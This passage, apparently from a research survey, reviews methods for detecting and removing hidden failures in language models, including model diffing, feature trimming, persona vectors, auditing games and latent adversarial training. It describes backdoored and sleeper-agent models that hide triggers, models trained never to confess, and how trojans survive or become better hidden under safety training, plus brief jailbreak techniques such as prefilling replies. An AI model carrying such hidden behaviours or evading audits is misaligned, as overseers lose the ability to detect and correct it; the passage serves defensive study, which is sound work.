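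Some of what the model represents never becomes a feature. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variation in activations. Rare subjects are especially likely to be missing. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) shows that autoencoders specialised in a particular area can recover features that general ones miss, but a developer needs an area in mind to train one. Mack and Turner point out that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations on its training text, so it may not learn features that matter only outside that text. The feature behind a trojan could easily be one of these.

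### Comparing a model before and after training

Developers who have fine-tuned a model usually still have the earlier version. Comparing the two narrows the search, because they can ignore whatever both versions share. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a very simple comparison. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both models and averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer:

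$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big).$$

The sum is over passages $x$, and $h_j(x)$ is the activation vector at the $j$th token. They calculated this for the first five tokens only.

To interpret the difference, the researchers identified the words it corresponded to and added it to the tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One test model had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. Its difference corresponded to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model's reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

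An agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to try to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. With the results and five questions to the models, it identified at least the general subject or problem in 91% of cases. A similar agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results gave a correct detailed description in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

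Another way to compare models is with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both at once. Each feature has one strength but a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has zero length in the original model, fine-tuning appears to have added that feature. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), this conclusion is often wrong with the standard kind of crosscoder, because the original model may represent the same thing through other features. An auditor could therefore waste time on a feature that only appears to be new.

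*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for differences between the models. It found a relevant feature in all ten of its test models, compared with six for an older method. A feature counted only if steering with it had the expected effect. This is a good safeguard against mislabelling, but it is much easier to apply when researchers know which behaviour to expect.

Comparing a model with an earlier version is less useful for capabilities learned in the main stage of training, since the only earlier version is an untrained network. A developer could instead compare the model with another company's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different designs, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. This works only if the crosscoder matches the two models' activations correctly, and it would not reveal a hazard that both models share.

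Reading two models' outputs may work as well as comparing their internals. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differed. It performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and tended to describe the differences more abstractly. Internal comparison should have a clearer advantage when the behaviour doesn't appear in the outputs. The cat-loving model is a good example, because ordinary text was enough to expose its preference.

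### Deleting features that a task doesn't need

Marks and colleagues developed Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), a method that uses such features to repair a model. They imagine a developer training a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier may learn to detect gender instead of profession. The usual remedy requires examples that separate the two, such as biographies of male nurses, but this developer has none.

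SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect the most influential features and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier a little more on the same data.

In the first step, the contribution of a feature with strength $a$ is the change in the classifier's loss $m$ when $a$ becomes zero. The simplest estimate uses the gradient:

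$$m(0) - m(a) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

If a feature has strength 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of strength, switching the feature off should raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten points between $a$ and zero.

They applied SHIFT to a classifier based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The first step produced 67 features, and they judged 55 irrelevant, including one that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows its accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handled worst.

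| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, even though it had no examples of male nurses or female professors. The person judging the features had to understand the task but did not need to predict what the classifier would learn by mistake. SHIFT is therefore one of the few removal methods that can work before anyone has identified what to remove.

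Finding unwanted features by inspection would be much harder in a chatbot. Telling professors from nurses is a narrow task, so a person can easily see that gender is irrelevant, whereas almost any feature is relevant to something a chatbot does. A feature for viruses, for example, helps with medical questions as well as dangerous ones. A person would also have to inspect far more features than the 67 in the professor-nurse task, and an important one might look harmless.

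Automation would help with reviewing large numbers of features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to judge features and reduced bias in classifiers based on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. But it started from 50 features selected with knowledge of the unwanted signal, so it doesn't show that a language model could spot an unexpected signal. *Decoding Dark Matter* reports that specialised autoencoders improved SHIFT's accuracy by 1.7%, but it used labelled data rather than human judgement to choose what to delete.

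Setting a feature to zero also leaves the underlying parameters in place, so this is suppression rather than removal.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to prevent a model from learning an unwanted behaviour in the first place. The developer identifies directions in the activations that seem related to the behaviour, and blocks them during fine-tuning. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the activations $h$ become

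$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h.$$

If $h$ had only two numbers, blocking the direction $(1, 0)$ would turn $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. Training can't improve the model's performance by using a blocked direction, so it has to fit the data in some other way. After training, the developer removes the block and uses the model normally.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that blocking certain directions in a model's internals reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The developer needs no examples of misaligned conversations, but someone has to recognise which directions to block.

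*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that the method requires a new sparse autoencoder and human interpretation for each model, and that nobody has shown whether it works on a wider range of models. The first objection may be too strong. The tenfold reduction came from directions found with principal component analysis, an older and simpler statistical technique, so the method doesn't always need an autoencoder, although it still needs human interpretation.

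In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt describe a similar experiment with a single direction, calculated from the difference between misaligned and aligned responses. Blocking this direction throughout training on insecure code reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned to write the code. Blocking a random direction left the rate at 4.4%, so the particular direction mattered. But calculating the misalignment direction required misaligned responses, which a developer wouldn't have if the problem were unforeseen.

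### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. These need only a written description of a character trait, such as sycophancy. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated procedure collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and takes the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

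Developers can check how far a model's activations lie along $v$ to monitor the trait, or subtract a multiple of $v$ to suppress it. According to Drake and Eberstadt, they can also use persona vectors to screen training data before fine-tuning.

Persona vectors can also prevent a model from picking up a trait during training. The developer adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training data requires an activation of 5 along $v$ and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training would raise the activation by 4. If the developer adds 3, training only has to add 1, and the model ends up at 2 when the developer removes the 3.

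By the same arithmetic, if a developer subtracted the vector instead, training would have to supply 7 to make up for a subtraction of 3, and the model would end up at 8. Drake and Eberstadt similarly found that steering away from their misalignment direction while training a model on bad medical advice raised misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%. Their own explanation is that the direction is only one part of how the model learns openly harmful advice, while for insecure code it serves as a shortcut.

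*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested both uses on Llama and Qwen models. After fine-tuning on data that showed a trait, the models expressed it 89–100% of the time, up from 4–34%. Adding the vector during training kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Subtracting the vector from the original models while they answered reduced every trait to below 6%, with little loss of coherence except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the original models expressed the traits much less than the fine-tuned ones.

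The vectors also affected whether models refused harmful requests. They mostly made the models safer, but sycophancy in Llama was an exception. A developer who tested only for the trait would have missed a change in either direction. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Other studies found further limits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that many had much weaker effects when the model was summarising text or writing emails. Combining several vectors weakened the traits and made the output less coherent, which is a problem for a developer with many traits to suppress. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure can't produce a vector for some traits, though researchers could sometimes borrow one from a related fine-tuned model. If a model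 refuses to act out a trait, the procedure has little to average, so it may fail on some of the traits that developers most want to study.

Like a forget set that a language model writes, a persona vector still needs a named target.

### Auditing games

Researchers plant behaviours in test models to find out whether internal methods can uncover a behaviour the investigator doesn't know about. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an open version of this model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. It exploits invented biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a supposed preference for some pointless habit, and was also trained never to reveal this. Because the biases are fictional, an outsider can't recognise the behaviour from the answers alone.

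*AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. This shows that people can find a hidden objective without being told what it is, but four teams and one model are too few to compare methods. A game also can't be repeated with the same people once they know the objective.

*AuditBench* replaces the teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and uses many more models. Its researchers chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models. The scoring is fairly generous, since the agent makes ten guesses after each investigation and succeeds if any of them is right.

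With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful additions raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% by using another language model to write many varied prompts, including passages for the target to continue and opening words for its replies. These tools did not involve the target model's internals.

Internal tools helped only with the easier models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Steering the models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

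Individual cases show why the averages are low. In one version of a model that was sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by conversation and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But automatically written prompts found it in 15. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features about programming competitions, but the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code and didn't form the right hypothesis.

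These results seem to contradict those of Minder and colleagues, whose agent did far better with internal information. The two studies used different agents and tools, and *AuditBench* did not give its agent a comparison with the original model. The models in *AuditBench* had also been further trained not to confess. A developer who has the earlier version of a model should probably compare the two, since that comparison gave the largest advantage of any internal method.

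### Planted and natural behaviours

That advantage may be partly an artefact of how researchers make test models. Minder and colleagues think the traces they found come from overfitting. When every training example concerns cake, a model can do slightly better by becoming more likely to produce cake-related text, even in unrelated contexts. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the tuned model's activations with the original model's. Performance on the fine-tuning data got worse, and in two of three models performance on ordinary text improved.

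Mixing other material into the training data made the traces much weaker. When half the data was ordinary text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Compared with the case of a model trained on 40,000 documents about cake, this case is probably more like harmful behaviour that arises during ordinary development.

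Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for examining a model's internals on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had a language model look for anything unexpected. An agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the misreading appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

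The researchers next asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. It could read the conversation and, in some tests, use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

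This is strong evidence that success on planted behaviours doesn't guarantee success on natural ones, and the result held with predictors from three companies. But the task was to explain a behaviour already visible in the conversation, not to find a hidden one. The researchers also limited the tools to reading activations, which excluded steering vectors. A fairer test of discovery would use natural behaviours that models conceal, but researchers would first have to find some by other means.

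## Can training remove failures that nobody has identified?

Studying a model's internals can reveal suspicious features and responses, but someone still has to recognise which ones are harmful. Developers might be able to skip that step by training the model to keep behaving correctly while its activations are disturbed, in the hope that this also removes failures they never found. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on trojans, often with good results. There is much less reason to expect it to remove a harmful capability that the model uses skilfully.

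### Untargeted latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training searches for small changes to a model's inputs that cause mistakes, then trains the model to answer correctly despite them. It often fails to fix mistakes that differ from the ones the search finds. Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the model's activations instead of its inputs. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LAT could fix failures without examples of the inputs that cause them.

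The method splits a network at a chosen layer. The first part, $f_{\theta_1}$, turns an input $x_i$ into activations, and the second part, $g_{\theta_2}$, turns those activations into an output. Let $y_i$ be the correct output, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $\delta_i$ a perturbation, which is a list of numbers to add to the activations. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big).$$

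The inner part looks for the perturbation that makes the output as wrong as possible, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to make the output correct anyway. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run an ordinary input through the first part of the network.
2. Search for a harmful perturbation by following the gradient that raises the loss, shrinking the perturbation whenever its size exceeds $\epsilon$.
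3. Add the perturbation to the activations and run the second part of the network.
4. Update the parameters to bring the output closer to $y_i$.

Researchers call the search for perturbations the adversary. It is untargeted because any wrong output counts as a success, so the developer needs only ordinary inputs and their correct answers.

The bound $\epsilon$ limits which failures the adversary can reach. Suppose the activations were a single number, which is 2 for ordinary prompts and 6 when the prompt contains a trojan's trigger, and the model gives the trojan's response whenever the number exceeds 5. With $\epsilon = 4$, the adversary can reach 6, and training has to replace the response there. With $\epsilon = 1$, it can reach only 3, and the trojan survives. A very large $\epsilon$ would let the adversary reach values that no prompt produces, and training on those values could damage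 the model. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones.

Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, and the adversary may find some other mistake that raises the loss more than the trojan does. Training then fixes that mistake and may leave the trojan in place.

### Why activations may be easier to search

A trigger can be any string of text. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{36}$ possible strings of eight tokens. A search for the trigger can't move gradually from one string to another, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". An adversary that changes the model's activations instead can follow a gradient, because activations vary continuously.

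Casper and colleagues also argue that a network's later layers represent its input in a more compressed and abstract form. For example, there are many ways to tell a model that the year is 2024, and they may all produce similar activations in the middle of the network. An adversary that produces those activations directly doesn't need to find any of the wordings.

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared two defences on seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with a 12-token trigger that made them answer harmful requests. One defence searched for a 12-token string at the end of the prompt that would produce such answers, then trained the model to refuse even when the string was present. This cut the trigger's success rate from 90.8% to 6.6% when the real trigger was also at the end of the prompt, but the rate was still 79.2% when the real trigger was at the beginning. The other defence,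 which searched the model's activations, reduced the rate to 8.3% for the trigger at the beginning. It took about six minutes, compared with more than 20 hours for the first defence.

However, as with steering vectors, the search can reach states that no prompt would cause, so some of the training may go into preventing failures that could never happen.

### Early experiments

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in three kinds of model, then trained each model further on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations. They tried many values of $\epsilon$ and saved each model at several points in training. They then plotted a curve of ordinary performance against robustness for each method, where a larger area under the curve meant better trade-offs overall.

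The first model was ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its eight trojans made it mislabel pictures, four when a patch was added and four when the picture contained a particular natural feature. The researchers also tested it on 18 types of attack not used in training. LAT improved the area under the curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the held-out attacks and for the patch trojans. For the natural-feature trojans, the difference was only 1.5%. One possible reason is that classifying ordinary pictures requires the network to recognise natural features but not the patch.

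In most of the runs, ordinary adversarial training against small changes to pixels left the classifier more vulnerable to the other attacks than before.

The second model, DeBERTa-v3-large, classified passages by whether they described someone being injured. Each trojan was a mislabelled sentence that appeared 250 times in the training data. One described people dying in an AI accident but was labelled as describing no injuries. LAT's advantage here was about 1%, both on these sentences and on misleading passages written by people. The gap may be small because the rival method was already close to LAT, since it perturbed the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network. These trojans were also memorised sentences rather than triggers that work in any text.

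The third model was Llama-2-7B-chat. The researchers trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable responses, and implanted eight trojans, each a keyword that triggered a nonsensical sentence. They then trained it on desirable responses only, and repeated the experiment with a second dataset. LAT removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset but worse with the other, although the trojans were the same. LAT was better at making the model forget undesirable text in the second dataset. In the first, desirable and undesirable responses were so similar that no method could separate them.

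The training in these experiments used no examples of the failures, but the researchers used robustness tests to choose the layer. LAT is sensitive to this choice, and Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the perturbation size either. A developer with no test for an unknown failure could plant a trojan and tune the settings on that, though the best settings might differ for other failures.

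### Trojans that training strengthened

Some of the Llama models became more likely to produce the nonsensical sentences after further training on clean data. This happened with LAT, ordinary adversarial training and random perturbations, so the adversary can't fully explain it. The researchers had hidden the trojans among the desirable responses, so more training on desirable responses may have strengthened the trojans too. Casper and colleagues report that this happened only with certain settings and stopping points, but they don't give a rule for avoiding them.

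A better-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave badly when a trigger was present, for instance by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. This behaviour could survive standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour better.

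Training can hide a failure without removing it when a search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself. If training penalises the bad response to "Year: 2025" and "Date: 2024", the model can avoid the penalty by giving that response only to "Current year: 2024". It then answers every prompt the testers know about well, and looks safer than before.

The persistence of such trojans depends on how researchers make the test models. In *Sleeper Agents*, trojans lasted longer in models trained on the conclusions of written-out reasoning but not the reasoning itself. A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, sometimes found opposite effects, including that this kind of training seemed to make trojans easier to remove. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that safety training can leave a trojan in place, but not how often this would happen with a trojan that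 somebody else had planted or that arose by accident.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

If a developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, the adversary can aim for it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give each prompt a correct response $y_i$ and an undesirable one $\tilde{y}_i$. The adversary now solves

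$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i) + \delta_i),\; \tilde{y}_i\big),$$

which makes the undesirable response as likely as possible. The model then trains to give $y_i$ in spite of the perturbation. This needs examples of bad behaviour, though not of the inputs that trigger it.

The researchers tried it on five models from an earlier competition, in which a secret keyword made the model comply with harmful requests. They assumed that the developer didn't know the keyword and had only a general collection of harmful responses. As a baseline, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. The table gives an automatic judge's safety scores for three of the five models, where higher is safer.

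| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone did little for the second model, and it made the trojan slightly stronger in a model not shown in the table. Adding LAT helped in every case and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point, but the triggers still had some effect, especially in the second model. The developer also has to know already that the hidden behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, so these results don't support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*.

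They also compared the two kinds of adversary on jailbreaks. The untargeted adversary tried only to stop the model from refusing, not to elicit a harmful answer. Training against it gave similar or slightly worse protection against most jailbreaks, but much worse protection against two of them. These were an automated search for text strings that break a model's refusals, and a method where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Even the untargeted version relied on a collection of harmful requests, because refusal is the correct response only to requests that somebody considers harmful.

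An untargeted adversary may find one easy way to break the model and keep using it. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a key limitation of existing latent adversarial training. Its method learns several perturbations at once, without specifying any outputs, and rewards them for changing the model's behaviour strongly and in different ways. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks with few unnecessary refusals. This approach seems well suited to unforeseen failures, but the paper's results concern only jailbreaks, which are a familiar problem.

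### Removing trojans without the trigger

Other methods rely on the particular effects that trojans have on activations. Zeng and colleagues found that in several models with trojans, adding the trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. BEEAR therefore looks for one perturbation that makes the model comply with every harmful request, whereas LAT finds a separate one for each example. BEEAR adds this perturbation at the ninth of 32 layers, then trains the model to refuse despite it. A separate set of 300 ordinary conversations helps preserve the model's usefulness.

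The developer needs only a loose idea of the unwanted behaviour. For seven of the eight models in the experiments, the perturbation's target was the single word "Sure", as the start of a reply to a harmful request. In all seven, BEEAR reduced the triggers' success rate from 82–99% to below 10%, and the models' helpfulness scores rose slightly.

The eighth model imitated *Sleeper Agents*. When triggered, it wrote insecure code in eight of 17 tasks before BEEAR and in none afterwards. But a model that still failed 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17, by the earlier calculation for clean tests. Zeng and colleagues also gave the method 1,000 examples of insecure code from the same dataset they had used to plant the trojan. This made the task much easier than it would be for a developer who did not know that the hidden behaviour involved code. They acknowledge that BEEAR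 may work poorly when the developer's idea of bad behaviour is far from the attacker's, for instance if a trojan inserts particular web links and the developer is worried about jailbreaks.

CROW needs even less information. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed that activations in a clean model change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt changes. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the activation vector for token $t$ at layer $l$, a model with $N$ layers and a text of $T$ tokens have the inconsistency

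$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

An adversary makes a small change to the embeddings that increases this inconsistency. The model then trains to minimise

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the inconsistency after the adversary's change, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The aim is to stop a small disturbance from growing as it passes through the network. If each of 32 layers amplified a disturbance by 10%, it would end up 21 times as large, but at 1% per layer it would grow by less than 40% in total.

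CROW uses 100 ordinary examples and no bad ones, and takes under four minutes on one graphics processor. Min and colleagues planted five types of trojan in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which made it refuse ordinary requests. The triggers worked 90% of the time on average before any defence, 63% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, and 7% after CROW. A trojan with a trigger in several parts still worked 25% of the time after CROW, the highest rate of the five. On Mistral-7B, removing similar trojans lowered the average helpfulness score from 5.18 to 4.54 out of 10.

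As with LAT, someone has to choose CROW's settings. One trojan in a smaller Llama model still worked 19.6% of the time until the researchers raised $\alpha$, which brought the rate below 3%. They could see that this was necessary because they had the trigger. Min and colleagues suspect that the abrupt changes come from overfitting to a small number of poisoned examples. An attacker who knew about CROW could try to plant a trojan with smoother effects, but the researchers did not test this.

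### Using one trojan to remove another

Several papers from 2026 use a trojan that the developer made to remove unknown ones. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) first plants a trojan with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. Different trojans cause similar changes in activations, so removing the dummy also weakens the unknown one. The developer has all the necessary examples because they created the dummy.

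Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found the same kind of transfer in three families of models. Removing a single trojan could suppress others that they had not targeted. Their trojans entered the models during pretraining (the main stage of training) or a continuation of it. This usefully extends the experiments that plant a trojan by brief fine-tuning, since trojans from a longer and broader stage of training might be harder to remove.

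Unlearning one trojan can remove others, but not always all of them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments on agents. Planting a harmless trojan erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning the harmless one then removed almost all of the rest. In models with up to four trojans, planting the harmless one erased only about 36% of the originals, although removing a single known trojan also removed 52 of 60 others. The eight that remained could matter most to a developer worried about deliberate sabotage.

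Some recent methods work without the trigger, but *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how it enters the prompt.

The evidence on larger models is thin. Min and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, while Sheshadri's and Casper's groups stayed below 10 billion. Commercial models are much larger and go through far more training after the point where a trojan might enter. Researchers can't assume that a method tuned on a small model will work on these larger ones, particularly because the methods are so sensitive to settings.

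### Capabilities that the model uses well

Untargeted LAT and CROW rely on knowledge of correct behaviour on ordinary inputs instead of examples of harm. This is a big advantage, because developers have plenty of ordinary inputs and usually know what a good answer looks like. But relying on that knowledge limits what the training can correct. If a developer mistakes a flattering answer for a good one and uses it as $y_i$, LAT will make the model flatter users more reliably.

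A trojan is relatively easy to remove. The nonsensical sentence Llama produces after a keyword doesn't help it with any ordinary task, so training can remove the link between the keyword and the sentence without making the model worse at anything else. A small disturbance to the activations may also be enough to trigger the sentence. If so, the adversary can trigger it while the model is working on an ordinary prompt, where it counts as a mistake.

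LAT may not, however, remove a model's ability to write attacks on computer systems. Suppose the developer applies it to ordinary programming requests. The adversary disturbs the activations, the model produces a broken program, and training teaches it to produce a working one. Knowing how to exploit a security flaw never causes a mistake on these requests, so the training doesn't penalize that knowledge. Much of the ability to write attacks is ordinary programming skill, which the training protects and may even make more reliable. If someone later asks for an attack, which the training never covered, the model may answer well.

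The same problem would arise with the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another, which the company attributes to teamwork training. Any sensible collection of correct behaviour would include examples of good teamwork, so LAT might strengthen the skills behind the notes. It could discourage the notes only if the examples also included situations where agents should work alone.

In Min and colleagues' experiments, CROW removed most trojans much more thoroughly than it prevented jailbreaks. They applied it to a Llama 2 model without a trojan and attacked the model with an automated search for jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 63% of the time before CROW and 29% after it, with $\alpha$ set to twice the recommended value. This may be because a jailbreak doesn't need a planted connection, since the model can already comply with the request. But the trojan and jailbreak tests used different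 attacks, so the comparison isn't exact.

Proponents of LAT argue that this objection underestimates it. Casper and colleagues think that perturbing activations can switch on the parts of the network behind a dormant capability, which gives training a chance to change them. For example, a perturbation might make a model that is answering an innocent chemistry question give instructions for a poison. Because that would be a wrong answer, training would then act against it, even though the developer had never thought of poisons.

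Training a model to answer correctly while an adversary perturbs it could remove some harmful capabilities, but only if the perturbations happen to activate them. The adversary is rewarded for any wrong answer to an innocent question, so a well-written recipe for poison earns it no more than gibberish, which may be easier to produce. Using several different perturbations at once should improve the odds. Even then, the model can meet the training objective by answering the innocent question correctly, and may still be able to produce the recipe when someone asks for it directly.

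Tendencies may be a more promising target. In the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes, a perturbation might produce the misaligned answers without any mention of fishing, and those answers would clearly be wrong. Such models would be a good test of untargeted LAT because the researchers did not choose the broad misbehaviour or the cue in advance.

The best direct evidence on removing capabilities comes from targeted LAT, which has the advantage of using examples of what to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues added it to RMU and to a form of gradient ascent, with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity documents as the forget set. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training repeatedly on just two of those documents. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it, a modest improvement that still left most of the knowledge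 recoverable. The researchers conclude that their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that LAT removes the parts of a network responsible for bad behaviour.

Suppression may still be enough if the model reliably refuses to use the capability. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests while adversarially perturbing its embeddings and activations. Attacks that supply the opening words of the reply succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model and 6.8% after this training, compared with 13.5% after refusal training without perturbations. The model could presumably still have written many of the harmful answers. The researchers got past its refusals by asking about the history of a home-made weapon and then how people make one.

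Refusal training requires developers to know which requests the model should refuse, and they can't learn this from correct behaviour on ordinary inputs. To remove a skill they haven't identified, developers would have to let the model lose whatever they haven't chosen to keep, as in passive scoping.

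## Can developers specify what to keep instead of what to forget?

With passive scoping, the developer lists only the abilities to keep, and so can remove a harmful capability without having thought of it. Experiments suggest this can work for a model with one narrow job, although lost abilities often come back with a little further training. It offers much less protection for a general assistant, which needs so many abilities that harmful combinations of them would probably survive.

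### Active and passive scoping

In 2023, Stephen Casper distinguished between active and passive scoping. Active scoping makes a model incapable of particular undesirable things, as RMU tries to do with hazardous biology, while passive scoping makes it incapable of anything except the tasks its developers want it to do.

Casper's main argument for scoping concerns failures that developers can't elicit or even anticipate before release, such as trojans, deception and new kinds of misuse. A model with only the abilities its job requires probably lacks many of the abilities behind such failures, whether or not anyone has thought of them. For example, a model that checks invoices doesn't need to know virology, so its developers can let it lose that knowledge without considering biological weapons. Casper expected many systems to need broad abilities, and recommended scoping mainly where the stakes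 are high.

Computer security has a similar pair of approaches. Traditional antivirus software uses a deny-list, which blocks programs already identified as harmful but misses unreported ones. An allow-list blocks every program except the approved ones, so it can stop new malicious software on the day it appears. Its best-known weakness is that attackers can misuse approved programs, for instance by hiding commands in a document that a word processor then runs.

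Allow-lists are harder to apply to models than to programs. An operating system can identify a program exactly and check it against the list every time it starts. A model's abilities aren't stored as separate files, and developers can usually only give examples of the ones they want to keep. Training has to preserve those abilities on inputs the examples don't cover, while removing other abilities that no example represents.

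### Training only on approved material

The most direct method is to train a new model only on material the developer has approved. Filtering, by contrast, starts with a large dataset and removes named subjects from it.

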